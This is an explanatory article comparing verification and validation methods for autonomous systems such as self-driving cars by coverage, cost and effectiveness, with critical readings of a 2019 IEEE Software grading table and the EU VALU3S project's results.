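# Comparing verification and validation methods for autonomous systems by coverage, cost and effectiveness

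## The methods and the three criteria

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions from what it senses, without step-by-step human control. Self-driving cars, inspection drones, household robots and many spacecraft are examples. Engineers check these systems by verification and validation (V&V), using about a dozen methods that range from tabulating possible failures to driving on public roads for months. No project can afford every method in full, so three criteria help engineers choose among them: coverage (the share of some stated space, such as the code or the traffic situations, that a method has exercised), cost, and effectiveness (the share of the defects present that a method finds).

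### Why autonomous systems are hard to check

Autonomous systems are hard to cover with tests partly because their surroundings vary so much. A car in a city can meet rain, roadworks, cyclists and other drivers' mistakes in any combination, and Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the number of test inputs as "so large as to be effectively infinite". Older machines also had endless possible inputs, but their physical behaviour followed an order that engineers could use to reduce testing. A course text, roboticlab.eu's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, uses braking as its example. Above a critical speed the car cannot stop in time, and once engineers have found that speed they can skip all the lower ones. Software decisions have no such order, so a program that behaves well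 at 60 km/h may behave badly at 50.

Learned components make this worse. Many autonomous systems recognise objects with neural networks, whose connections are set by training rather than by a programmer. In *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Concas, Nurminen and colleagues (2020) call these networks black boxes because it is hard or impossible to tell what each layer does. An engineer who sees a wrong output therefore has no faulty line of code to correct. For example, a few stickers on a road sign can make a network misread it, even when a person would still read it correctly.

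Nobody can write a complete specification for an autonomous system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of thirty researchers and practitioners, lists defining properties as an open problem. One of its examples is a robot that should "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". It is not obvious how to test whether the robot has done so.

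A software update, deployment in a new town or a new law can also invalidate results that took months to collect. Concas and colleagues ask whether engineers must repeat the whole validation after every change or can rerun only some of the tests, but they do not answer the question.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that it does what its users and surroundings need, including what the specification left out. Suppose the specification of a delivery robot reads "stop for any person standing within two metres". The robot does this every time and passes verification, but it does not stop for a child sitting on the pavement. No test derived from that specification would have caught the problem, because the specification covers only people who are standing.

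Car makers usually arrange verification and validation in a V shape. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Shetiya, Vyas and Renukuntla (2024) describe the left arm as running down from requirements through architecture and design to code, and the right arm as running back up through unit tests (of single pieces of code), integration tests and acceptance tests. Each level on the right corresponds to a level on the left. The link between requirements and acceptance tests is validation, and the links below it are verification.

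### Methods that analyse a design

Some methods need only a design and people who understand it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts, write down each way a part can fail and trace the effects. For example, the camera lens fogs, the software stops detecting pedestrians and the car does not brake. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that cause it, such as a fogged camera together with a dead radar. The newer system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies unsafe control actions, including those in which no part fails, such as a correct brake command that comes too late.

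Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system, or more often a model of it, has a stated property. A model checker checks every state the model can reach, a theorem prover derives the property from axioms, and static analysis applies similar reasoning directly to program code. The advantage over any finite set of test runs is completeness. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, consider testing and simulation alone insufficient to ensure that a robot is correct. However, according to roboticlab.eu, the computation required explodes as the model grows. A proof about a model also doesn't cover anything the modeller left out.

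Engineers also read each other's models and code. This manual review is an old method and still among the most common in practice.

### Methods that run the system

All the other methods involve executing tests, and roboticlab.eu divides each test into three steps: generating a test case, executing it and judging the result. The rule or person that judges the result is called the test oracle. It may compare the outcome with that of a trusted reference model, or only check for forbidden states such as a collision.

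Simulation executes the test in a computed world. It comes as a ladder, and each rung swaps a piece of model for the real thing:

- Model in the loop (MIL): a model of the controller drives a model of the vehicle. This is still close to design analysis.
- Software in the loop (SIL): the real code runs, on ordinary computers.
- Hardware in the loop (HIL): the real control unit receives artificial camera, radar and laser-scanner data and sends out steering and braking commands; a simulator works out their effect and feeds it back to the unit.

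Shetiya and colleagues add another level, vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real car reacts to simulated traffic.

Functional testing gives the system inputs and compares its behaviour with the requirements, regardless of how the code works. Integration testing combines components that have passed their own tests and checks for faults in how they interact. For example, a perception module that reports distances in feet and a planner that takes them in metres can each work correctly alone but fail together.

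Fault injection means deliberately putting faults into a system to see how it responds. According to Concas and colleagues, testers can subject hardware to abnormal temperatures or voltages, feed software unusual inputs, or distort the data from a car's sensors. FMEA, by contrast, relies on people's judgment of what would happen after a failure.

Empirical testing puts the real machine on a track or a public road. Testers can stage and repeat situations on a track, while on the road they can't choose what the machine encounters, which may include situations nobody would have thought to stage. Physical tests are accurate by definition, according to roboticlab.eu, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and testers can control and observe less than they could in a simulator. Demonstrating a very low failure rate would take billions of hours of driving, based on figures that Concas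 and colleagues cite.

Two further methods test for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and it relies on the tester's skill and ingenuity. Fuzzing automates part of this work by feeding a program large numbers of malformed or random inputs until something fails.

One project may use many of these methods together. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for it in a formal language, proved some properties of its software, injected faults, and ran the arm in simulation and on a physical testbed. Runtime monitors (small programs that check the system as it runs) detected injected faults. The physical tests showed that hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

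### What developers use

There is little evidence on how often developers use each method. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, asked developers how they had checked their autonomous components, and 34 answered. The figures were 20% for simulation-based testing, 19% for unit and integration testing, 18% for manual reviews or inspections, and 3% for automated model analysis, the closest entry to formal verification.

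These percentages are probably shares of all the ticks rather than of the 34 respondents, since respondents could tick several methods and 19% of 34 is about 6.5 people. If each person ticked four methods, a 20% share for simulation would mean that 80% of them used it. The ranking still holds, with the top three methods nearly level, but the percentages don't show how many developers use simulation.

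The answers are also older than the paper. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues collected them between April and June 2019 through personal contacts, mailing lists and conferences. The survey was small and skewed towards spacecraft. Of all respondents, 40% worked in the space sector and only 9% in the car industry. Only 12% of the components used machine learning.

The percentages for a neighbouring question, which had 36 respondents, do seem to be shares of people. Of these respondents, 83% had checked performance, 56% safety and 11% (four people) security.

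### Coverage depends on what one counts

Coverage is the fraction of a space that a method has exercised. The figure is meaningless unless the space is specified, and the spaces commonly used differ a good deal.

| Space | What the percentage counts | What 100% leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Lines, branches or paths that ran at least once | Functions nobody wrote; lines that ran but fail on other inputs |
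| Requirements | Requirements with at least one test | Needs that nobody wrote down |
| Scenarios or operating conditions | Types of scenario, or listed conditions, that occurred in a test | Types missing from the list; rare variants of a listed type |
| Faults | Listed faults that engineers injected or analysed | Faults missing from the list; accidents in which nothing fails |

A scenario is a described sequence of events and surroundings, such as another car cutting in. The system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions engineers designed it for, such as roads, weather and speeds. Testers can also count combinations of input values.

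If one team reports 95% coverage of code branches and another reports 60% coverage of scenarios, the figures don't show which team tested better, because the percentages have different denominators and there is no way to convert one into the other. A single run can execute a line that divides distance by speed, and so cover it fully, without ever trying a speed of zero. A thousand varied traffic scenarios may never reach the code that handles a broken sensor.

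Different measures can give very different coverage figures for the same data set. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted over 200,000 scenarios from more than 40,000 km of vehicle trajectories that drones had filmed over German motorways. They sorted the scenarios into 10 categories and labelled them with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Their first measure counts the scenarios for each of the 180 pairs of tag and category, caps each count at a chosen number n, and divides the total by 180 × n. With n = 10, the result was 100%, because every pair had at least ten scenarios. Their second measure, the share of recorded moments that fall inside at least one scenario, was about 75%.

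The missing quarter consisted of moments when there was no nearby vehicle or none did anything on the list. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the car under study), would bring the second measure to 100% as well, without any new driving. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a category as crude as "driving on motorway" could do the same. A team can therefore raise its coverage by changing its list, so readers need to see the list to interpret the percentage.

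They also explain, following earlier work by Alexander and others, why two popular measures, kilometres driven and failures found, do not qualify as coverage. Neither can be expressed as a percentage, because kilometres driven have no upper limit and the total number of failures is unknown.

Researchers have not agreed on what coverage should measure. Tahir and Alexander searched the literature up to August 2019, collected 125 articles on checking self-driving vehicles and related systems, and kept the 26 that used some form of coverage. Twelve measured coverage of requirements, eight measured coverage of scenarios (which unfold over time), and six measured coverage of situations (the internal and external circumstances a vehicle can face). This classification is partly the reviewers' interpretation, because 12 of the 26 articles never named their criterion. The same three criteria appear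 in *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025). *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relays the complaint that authors define "scene", "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently.

In 23 of Tahir and Alexander's 26 articles, the experiments ran only in simulation, so the coverage figures in this literature mostly measure coverage of simulated worlds.

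### Cost, effectiveness and efficiency

The cost of a method is the staff hours, computing, equipment and calendar time that it uses. These do not add up neatly, but it helps to separate what a team pays once from what it pays for every run:

cost of n runs = set-up cost + n × cost per run

A good simulator takes a long time to build, but each test then costs very little. On the road, the thousandth hour of testing costs about as much as the first, so which method is cheaper depends on how many tests are run. Shetiya and colleagues list the expenses of physical testing (prototypes, permits, test roads and crash damage) but give no figures, which is common in this field.

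The remaining two measures are ratios:

effectiveness = defects found ÷ defects present

efficiency = defects found ÷ cost

Suppose a system has 40 defects, and method A finds 20 of them in 100 staff hours while method B finds 10 in 20 hours.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 10 |
| Hours | 100 | 20 |
| Effectiveness | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |
| Efficiency | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2 defects an hour | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 defects an hour |

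A is twice as effective as B, but B is two and a half times as efficient, so the better choice depends on what is scarce. A team cannot assume that running B for longer would make up the difference. At a constant 0.5 defects an hour, B would find 50 defects in 100 hours, but the system has only 40. The rate has to fall, and it may fall to zero early if the other 30 defects are of a kind that B cannot detect.

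A worse problem is that nobody knows the total number of defects in a real project. Researchers get around this in two main ways. They can plant known defects and count how many a method finds, but the result is only reliable if the planted defects resemble real ones. Or they can use the number of defects found by all the methods combined as the total. This overstates every method's effectiveness, because the total excludes the defects that all of them missed. A plain count also ignores severity, so a misspelt log message counts as much as a failure to brake.

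### How much the methods overlap

Together A and B find somewhere between 20 and 30 defects:

found by A or B = 20 + 10 − found by both

If A's twenty defects include all ten of B's, the pair finds 20, and running B after A takes 20 hours without finding any new defects. If the two sets don't overlap, the pair finds 30, or 75% of the total. If the methods find defects independently of each other, A would catch about half of B's ten, since it catches half of all defects, and the pair would find about 25.

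So the value of a method depends on what the team has already run. B finds 0.5 defects an hour on its own, but after A it finds between 0 and 0.5 new defects an hour. A's rate can fall too if B goes first, because A then adds between 10 and 20 new defects in its 100 hours, or 0.1 to 0.2 an hour. A table that gives each method one effectiveness score cannot show this, and a team that picks the two highest scores may end up with two methods that find the same defects.

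If two methods are independent, testers can use their overlap to estimate the unknown total number of defects. They multiply the two counts and divide by the number of shared defects. If one method finds 20 defects, the other finds 10, and 5 are shared, the estimate is 20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40. However, easy defects tend to show up under every method, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

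Methods can also improve each other, a benefit that defect counts don't measure. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person assemble a table and should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right. Researchers checked the handover by formal verification, simulation-based testing and physical experiments, and used the output of one technique to correct the models or requirements behind the others. Farrell and colleagues say it is still an open question how much overall confidence such a combination justifies, partly because it is hard to be sure that the different techniques checked the same property.

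## A 2019 table that scores ten methods

*Validation of Autonomous Systems*, a 2019 article by Christof Ebert and Michael Weyrich in the magazine *IEEE Software*, lists ten methods in a table and gives each a plus, a zero or a minus for coverage, effectiveness and efficiency. Ebert is managing director of Vector Consulting Services, a firm in Stuttgart, and Weyrich directs an institute for industrial automation at the University of Stuttgart.

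### The map of methods

Before grading the methods, Ebert and Weyrich sort them along two axes. One separates manual methods from automatic ones. The other separates white-box methods, whose workings and coverage can be inspected, from black-box methods.

| | White box | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Simulation | Simulation; brute-force real-world use; intelligent validation |
| Manual | Simulation; function test; fault injection; negative requirements; FMEA and FTA | Simulation; brute-force real-world use; experiments; penetration testing and other quality tests |

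"Brute-force real-world use" means driving the finished system through real traffic and recording what happens. Negative requirements describe what the system must never do, even when people misuse or attack it. "Intelligent validation" is the paper's name for methods in which artificial intelligence creates or selects the tests.

The map doesn't separate the methods very well. Simulation sits in all four boxes and real-world use in two, while integration testing is missing, although it has a row in the table of scores. Methods overlap partly because testers can use the same method in different ways. *Validierung Automatisierter und Autonomer Fahrzeuge* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2019), a German version for car engineers, gives function testing as an example. It is white-box when testers record which branches of the code ran, and black-box when they choose scenarios and look only at which functions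 those scenarios exercised.

The manual–automatic axis matters because engineers have to test again after software updates, and a test that runs automatically is much easier to repeat.

### The scores

The table also gives a strategy for retesting after a change, which engineers call regression testing.

| Method | Coverage | Effectiveness | Efficiency | Retesting after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
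| Simulation (MIL, SIL, HIL) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Repeat the affected scenarios |
| Function test | 0 | + | + | Repeat the cases for affected operations |
| Integration test | 0 | + | + | Generate the test cases again |
| Fault injection | − | + | − | Introduce a few selected defects |
| Negative requirements | 0 | + | + | Reuse the negative cases |
| FMEA and FTA | 0 | + | + | Retest the changed components |
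| Experiments and empirical tests | + | + | 0 | Repeat the tests for the changed function |
| Penetration testing and fuzzing | − | − | + | Retest the affected components |
| Brute-force real-world use | 0 | + | − | Repeat the drives |
| Intelligent validation | + | + | + | Reuse test cases from a dependency database |

These scores come from the authors' proof, which Weyrich's institute has put online. The printed article may differ, since authors can still correct a proof.

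### Reasons for the scores

Ebert and Weyrich list strengths and weaknesses beside the grades but don't explain how these led to each plus or minus.

Simulation gets three zeros. It lowers the cost of validation and lets hardware and software teams work separately, but it takes a lot of computing power and tests only scenarios somebody has already thought of. Adding real components can narrow the gap between simulation and reality a little. For example, testers can point a real camera at a screen showing videos of traffic, or use small robots as the other cars so that radar and laser scanners have something solid to detect.

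Function testing can check every functional requirement, from sensing through decisions to actions, but Ebert and Weyrich consider it insufficient for a complete system. Integration testing gets the same grades. Testers can easily miss some of the many interfaces, and a failed test doesn't clearly show where the fault is.

The fault injection row seems to combine two activities. In the table, Ebert and Weyrich describe fault injection as a way to estimate how many defects remain, which normally means planting known defects. In the text, they describe disturbing hardware with abnormal currents and voltages, heavy-ion radiation or electromagnetic fields. Planting defects measures how good the tests are, while disturbing the hardware measures how robust the machine is, so the row's single plus for effectiveness is hard to interpret.

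FMEA and FTA get a plus for efficiency, although their listed weaknesses are heavy dependence on human knowledge and intensive labour. Experiments, such as load and heat tests, have the same two weaknesses but get a zero. The only other weakness listed for experiments is that they involve little or no automation, which is also true of most FMEA work.

Penetration testing and fuzzing get a minus for effectiveness because they often can't establish the security and safety of the whole system. This is a demanding standard for methods that look only for security weaknesses. Either method could find every security hole in a car and still get a minus, because braking faults would remain. FMEA and FTA are also specialised, yet they get a plus.

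Real-world driving gets a plus for effectiveness because it is closest to reality and tests all the systems at once. The listed weaknesses explain its minus for efficiency: most of the test cases are redundant, and covering enough situations takes a great deal of effort. The volume of data is also a burden, since a single stereo camera produces 100 gigabytes per kilometre, according to Ebert and Weyrich.

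The paper lists "comprehensive view and coverage" as a strength of real-world driving and "unclear coverage" as a weakness, and it grades the method zero for coverage. Both remarks can be true if they refer to coverage of different things. A drive exercises all the main parts of the car together, but nobody knows what share of possible traffic situations it includes. The plus that experiments get for coverage seems to refer to something else again, since the reason given is that they cover "a wide range of electrical systems". The coverage column therefore doesn't measure the same thing in every row.

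### Cognitive testing

Intelligent validation is the only method with three pluses. The paper's main example of it is a procedure called cognitive testing, which addresses a question Concas and colleagues left open about how much engineers must retest after a change.

Most of the retesting strategies in the table require engineers to know what a change affects. This is hard to know in a car, where many control units exchange data. Haberstock, Löcklin and Weyrich point out in *Validierung Autonomer Systeme* that a change to one component can cause a failure in another. Retesting only the changed component could miss the failure, but retesting everything after every update would be impractical.

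Ebert and Weyrich propose six steps:

1. Build a model of each component and a dependency model that records which components rely on which others.
2. Draw up a test strategy that can adapt as the system changes.
3. Identify the change and locate it in the network of components.
4. Combine the component models that are relevant to the change.
5. Analyse automatically how the change spreads through this combined model.
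6. Select the test cases that give the necessary coverage for the least effort.

Suppose an update lets a car's camera software detect pedestrians from farther away. The dependency model shows that the braking and steering modules use the camera's output but the seat heating does not, so the tool selects the braking and steering tests and skips the seat heating tests.

The analysis of the change uses model checking. In Ebert and Weyrich's *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), an article for the trade magazine *ATZ electronics worldwide*, a diagram gives the formal version. Each component *i* has a model Nᵢ and a specification Φᵢ of correct behaviour. The tool joins the models into one large model N and the specifications into one large specification Φ, and checks whether

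N ⊨ Φ

which means that the combined model satisfies the combined specification. If it does, the tool can issue a test certificate.

The same article describes another part of cognitive testing, which assesses the system's behaviour. Testers start from a database of scenarios, such as a child running in front of the car, each with a defined target behaviour. They feed the matching camera, radar and communication signals to the system and vary conditions such as the light. Software then extracts "actual rules" from the system's behaviour and compares them with "target rules", which people derive from laws, expert knowledge, simulations and the guidelines of ethics committees. This comparison is the test oracle. Haberstock and colleagues say testers can use the size of the deviation to identify the most critical situations and concentrate on those.

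The approach is sensible, but it depends heavily on the quality of the models. In the example above, the camera software and the seat heating might share a processor. If the new camera software overloads it and the dependency model doesn't include this link, the tool will skip the test that would have revealed the problem. Ebert and Weyrich say that their method "only requires" the specifications of the control models and their intended interactions, but writing such a specification for a neural network that recognises pedestrians is one of the hardest parts of the job.

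They also give no results for cognitive testing, which they present as a case study from industrial projects. They don't say how many tests it saved or how many faults it missed. Researchers could measure both by planting faults in a series of updates, running the full set of tests and the selected subset on each update, and counting the faults that only the full set caught.

### The table as evidence

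Ebert and Weyrich do not say who assigned the grades, what a plus means or what data they used. The grades are probably their own judgment, which has some value because both have long experience with such systems. But a reader can't check or reproduce the grades.

The grades also changed between two articles from the same month. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* contains nearly the same table, and three of its 30 grades differ, all of them for effectiveness:

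| Method | *IEEE Software* proof | *ATZ electronics worldwide* |
|---|---|---|
| Function test | + | 0 |
| Fault injection | + | − |
| Penetration testing and fuzzing | − | 0 |

The German version of the *ATZ* article has the same grades as the English one, so a misprint is unlikely to explain the differences. The grade for function testing may have changed because the *ATZ* table lists an extra weakness, "too much oriented towards components". The strengths and weaknesses of the other two methods are practically the same in both tables, yet fault injection went from a plus to a minus without any new argument against it. The effectiveness grades for these three methods are therefore unreliable.

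Cost has no column of its own, and efficiency is an imperfect substitute. Using the definitions from the previous section, the cost of a method is

cost = defects present × effectiveness ÷ efficiency

A method with low effectiveness and high efficiency must be cheap. If Ebert and Weyrich meant the same things by these words, their grades imply that penetration testing costs very little. A method with a plus for both, such as function testing, may find many defects at moderate cost or somewhat fewer at very low cost, so the grades don't show how much it costs.

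Ebert and Weyrich also have an interest in the method that came out best. Their slide deck from February 2021, *Systematic Validation for Automated Driving* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2021), presents Robo-Test, a start-up project at the University of Stuttgart that develops this kind of AI-based test selection. It mentions patents "filed since 2019", the year of the table, and cooperation with Bosch, Daimler and Vector. Ebert also edited the magazine column in which the *IEEE Software* article appeared. The three pluses may still be right, but they need independent support. The weaknesses listed beside them are substantial: the test environment takes great effort to set up, the computing demands are large, and few methods and tools exist yet. The plus for efficiency looks more like a forecast than a judgment based on experience.

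The table is still useful as an early overview for practitioners. It covers design analysis, simulation, security testing and road driving on two pages, although specialists in these methods often work separately. The column on retesting is especially practical, because a team that updates its software every month has to pay for retesting each time. The lists of weaknesses are more informative than the grades, since an engineer can check whether each weakness applies to their project.

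### Later versions

In 2021, the software news site InfoQ published an updated version, *Validation of Autonomous Systems*, with the same structure and much of the same text. Ebert and Weyrich are more open about their priorities in this version, and describe automatic black-box validation, the corner of the map that contains cognitive testing, as "our focus". As in the *ATZ* article, they say that the tools they name are meant to give ideas and are not recommendations.

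The 2021 InfoQ version gives classic methods more credit than the 2019 editorial introduction, which said that functional testing and brute force "won't help". The 2021 version describes classic methods as relevant for coverage in defined situations, with cognitive and scenario-based testing as a supplement. It also acknowledges that the rules extracted from a learned system are typically hard to understand, and that using them for systematic validation remains a challenge. This makes the central comparison in cognitive testing harder, because people can't easily judge a deviation between two rules if they don't understand one of them.

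Ebert and Weyrich say that the Robo-Test project has built a pilot environment and that cognitive methods can make testing more efficient, but again give no measurements. One of the few numbers in the text, the stereo camera's data output, has changed from 100 gigabytes per kilometre to 100 gigabytes per minute. The two figures agree only for a car travelling at 60 km/h.

A year later, Ebert, Bajaj and Weyrich (2022) replaced the grades with words in *Testing Software Systems*. Their table lists the types of defect that each method finds, its blind spots and the effort it takes. They say they based it on current standards and industry practice, supplemented by three decades of their own experience in testing and consulting. A team can use the table to look for methods that complement each other. For example, integration testing finds integration errors, which are a blind spot of unit testing.

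The effort ratings also make some of the 2019 grades look doubtful. Those grades implied that security testing, which includes penetration testing and fuzzing, was cheap, but Ebert and colleagues rate its effort as "very high", with only fuzzing partly automated. They rate cognitive testing as highly automated but also high in effort. Its weaknesses include poor coverage of quality requirements and the difficulty of tracing a failure to the software or hardware fault that caused it.

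## A European project that compared 53 methods

Ebert and Weyrich based their grades on their own judgment. VALU3S (Verification and Validation of Automated Systems' Safety and Security), a European research project that ended in 2023, brought together about 40 companies, research institutes and universities from ten countries. Its partners first counted the limitations of 53 methods, then improved some of the methods and measured what changed.

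The project aimed to cut the time and cost of checking automated systems for safety, cybersecurity and privacy. Automated systems include some that are not autonomous, such as the project's car that a person drives from a remote station. The partners tried out the methods on 13 systems, or "use cases", in the car, aerospace, railway, farming, health care and industrial robotics industries. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the European Union's public summary of the project's last phase, the partners designed or improved 48 methods and 44 tools.

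### The count of 400 limitations

For the first comparison, *Identified gaps and limitations of the V&V methods listed in D3.1* (Ferrari and Schlick, 2021) presents 400 entries from about 60 contributors, an average of 7.5 per method. Each entry describes one limitation of one method and belongs to a type, such as accuracy, cost or lack of automation.

| Family of methods | Number of methods | Average number of limitations |
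|---|---|---|
| Attack injection (fault injection with attacks as the faults) | 3 | 11.3 |
| Methods for particular types of system, including penetration testing | 4 | 10.0 |
| Formal verification of source code | 2 | 9.0 |
| Runtime verification | 3 | 8.3 |
| Fault injection | 6 | 8.1 |
| Simulation | 6 | 7.8 |
| General semi-formal analysis | 6 | 7.0 |
| Semi-formal analysis of safety, security and privacy | 8 | 6.9 |
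| General formal verification | 5 | 6.4 |
| Testing | 10 | 5.8 |

The most common type was functionality, with 69 entries, followed by accuracy with 56 and costs with 50. Functionality isn't one of the seven types Ferrari and Schlick define at the start, but in practice it covers whatever a method can't do or could do better.

### Why the count does not measure quality

The table is not a reliable ranking of the methods, with testing at the top and attack injection at the bottom, partly because every entry counts as one, however serious it is. Simulation-based robot verification has an entry because it accepts only two file formats for robot models and so loses features such as colour. Penetration testing has an entry for a more serious limitation. It can't detect some vulnerabilities, such as those behind "zero-day" attacks (attacks through holes that nobody knew about), so it could miss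 one that lets an attacker into a car.

The number of entries also depends on how the contributors wrote them. For simulation-based attack injection, they split one point about computing into three entries: the simulator may need expensive hardware, thorough campaigns take a long time, and running them in parallel saves time but needs more hardware. The same three entries appear almost word for word under simulation-based fault injection, so this one point accounts for six of the 50 cost limitations.

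Some entries describe no real problem. Under interface fault injection, which feeds invalid inputs to software components, a numbered cost entry ends with the statement that the cost is generally not significant. Nearly the same sentence appears under vulnerability and attack injection, but there it follows the words "no relevant gap" and isn't counted as a limitation. Staff costs are counted just as inconsistently. The need for specialists is a cost limitation of software-implemented fault injection, but penetration testing has no cost limitation, even though human resources are listed as its main cost.

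The average for testing is low partly because of how limitations were counted. Two of the ten testing methods build on model-based testing, which has 15 limitations. Ferrari and Schlick don't count inherited limitations again, so model-based mutation testing has only two. Counting all 15 for both methods would raise the average for testing from 5.8 to 8.8 and move the family from the lowest average to the fourth highest.

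Ferrari and Schlick also misreport the limitations of penetration testing. They write that it and model-based testing have the most, with 15 each, but their table gives penetration testing 5, and their list of entries also contains five. The method in the row above it, the verification of processors, does have 15, so they probably read the wrong line. Anyone relying on their sentence would rank penetration testing joint last of the 53 methods for limitations, although it has fewer than average.

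Ferrari and Schlick wanted to find out what the project should improve, not to rank the methods, and they warn that the list is not exhaustive and leans towards the project's own interests. For finding improvements, the individual entries are much more useful than the totals. For example, one form of fault injection works on a model of the system and can't be used on the finished product, while another needs a prototype or a real system. A team can see from these entries, but not from an average, that the two belong at different stages of a project.

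### The 28 criteria

The second comparison covered what changed when the partners used new or improved methods. *Evaluation report including the evaluation of the improved V&V processes* (Kanak, 2023) lists 28 criteria. Thirteen concern the verification and validation process, including the time needed to run the tests, the effort per test, the number of test cases, the coverage of the test set, and the cost of finding and fixing a bug. The other 15 concern the product, including how many safety requirements it violates and how often it recovers from a fault.

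Each use case team chose the criteria that suited its system and recorded their values at the start, which gave the baseline. After introducing the new methods it determined the values again. Both sets could be measurements or "qualified estimation". The teams often expressed the result as an improvement factor:

factor for effort, time or cost = baseline ÷ final value

factor for coverage = final value ÷ baseline

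A factor of 2 can therefore mean half the working hours or twice the coverage. The table gives some of the process results. The factors in its last two rows are calculated from the published values.

| Use case and new method | Criterion | Baseline | Final value | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cameras: simulated traffic | Effort per scenario | 1 person-day (estimate) | 0.5 person-day | 2 |
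| Traffic radar: simulated network faults | Effort per scenario | 1 person-day (estimate) | 1 person-hour | 8 |
| Remotely driven car: network fault injection | Statements covered in the communication module | 56% | 76% | 1.36 |
| Remotely driven car: automated tests | Cost per bug | 5.5 hours | About 3 hours | 1.8 |
| Aircraft engine controller: selective fault injection | Signals to inject faults into | 958 | 702 | 1.36 |

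### Traffic cameras and radar

The Czech company CAMEA makes roadside cameras and radars for tasks such as detecting speeding. It used to do most of its testing after installation. If the system mishandled a rare event, such as a car going the wrong way, engineers had to wait for it to happen again or stage it with their own vehicles. In the project, partners built a simulator in which testers can set the weather, light, traffic and number plates. Setting up a new scenario takes half a day on average, and running it takes minutes.

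The factor of 2 leaves out both the work of building the simulator and the low cost of repeating a finished scenario.

The factor of 8 comes from NetLoiter, a tool that disturbs the network connection between the radar and the cloud. Testing with it also found a bug that could leave the radar unusable after a firmware upgrade, so that someone had to drive out and repair it. CAMEA estimated that finding such problems earlier would reduce maintenance from 90 to 82 person-hours, a factor of only 1.1. This is an estimate because nobody had fixed the bug yet.

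### A remotely driven car

Roboauto, another Czech company, develops a system that lets a driver control a car over a network. Before the project, six automated tests of simulated driving executed up to 56% of the statements in the communication module. Adding network faults raised this to 76%. The gain is plausible because code that handles a broken connection runs only when the connection breaks. However, the same six tests covered only 16% of the statements in the whole system.

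The time spent per bug is harder to interpret. Kanak gives 5.5 hours for manual testing and about 3 hours for automated testing, but the times listed for each step add up to different totals. Six manual tests take 6 to 12 hours to prepare and 3 hours to run, and finding and fixing the one bug they reveal takes about an hour, for a total of 10 to 16 hours. With automation, preparation takes an hour and running the tests takes six minutes, so the total is about 2 hours if finding and fixing the bug takes just as long. The published figures may spread the preparation over several rounds of testing, but Kanak doesn't show the calculation. Depending on the method of counting, automation reduced the time per bug by a factor of about two to eight.

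Swedish partners also cut or delayed the simulated radio link to check that the car stops itself when messages arrive too late. Ordinary driving tests wouldn't trigger this safety function. These runs have no improvement factor because Roboauto had no such test before the project. The criteria therefore don't measure one of the main benefits of a new method, its ability to check something nobody checked before.

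### An aircraft engine controller

The engine controller provides the most detailed results on fault injection. The research institute RISE injected faults into a computer model with 958 signals. One of the limitations in the 2021 list was that this kind of fault injection lacked a preliminary analysis to weed out unnecessary experiments, so RISE added three versions of it:

| Preliminary analysis | Signals left | Reduction |
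|---|---|---|
| Inject-on-read | 408 | 57% |
| Inject-on-write | 550 | 43% |
| Pruning of signals | 702 | 27% |

Kanak prints the first two reductions the wrong way round, as 43% and 57%, which are the shares of signals that remain.

The two larger savings are also less useful than they look, because the results of inject-on-read are incomplete without those of inject-on-write, and together the two cover the full set of 958 signals (408 + 550). RISE developed pruning for this reason, so 27% is the more realistic saving. The time saved is an inference that assumes campaign time falls in proportion to the number of signals. Kanak also doesn't report how many failures, if any, the shorter campaigns missed, so it isn't clear whether those campaigns were less effective.

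The partners also used fault injection to assess a sensor voter, which compares redundant sensors to tolerate a faulty one. They measured error coverage, the probability that the system recovers once a fault has occurred. This differs from test coverage, which measures how much of the system the tests exercise. RISE found that the voter raised error coverage from 9% to 61%, while Collins Aerospace, which supplied the engine model, reported a rise from 0% to 100%. RISE had added noise that the voter doesn't directly correct, which probably explains part of the difference. Two teams can therefore test the same mechanism by the same method and get very different results, depending on the conditions they simulate.

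Collins also made one of the few direct comparisons of two methods on the same system. It compared Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly chosen inputs, with its own tool, SiLVer, which calculates the results for whole intervals of inputs at once. SiLVer typically took 25% to 33% less time for similar coverage. In some tests of the voter alone, it needed over 80% fewer test cases per input but took just over 35% less time, so each of its test cases must have taken longer. Comparing only the number of test cases would therefore overestimate the benefit.

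### Comparing across use cases

The second comparison shows whether a team improved on its own baseline, but it can't rank methods across use cases. For example, fault injection into the car's network and selective fault injection into the engine model both have a factor of 1.36. The first factor means that tests executed more code, and the second means that engineers had fewer signals to test. The equal factors don't show which method finds more defects.

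A large improvement factor may also reflect a poor starting point. The radar's network tests improved by a factor of 8 partly because each scenario had originally taken a full day of work. A company that had already automated its tests would have gained less. Some improvements came from changes in working conditions. At the chip maker NXP, effort fell by 13% when engineers could operate a radar test bench from off-site, where they could concentrate better.

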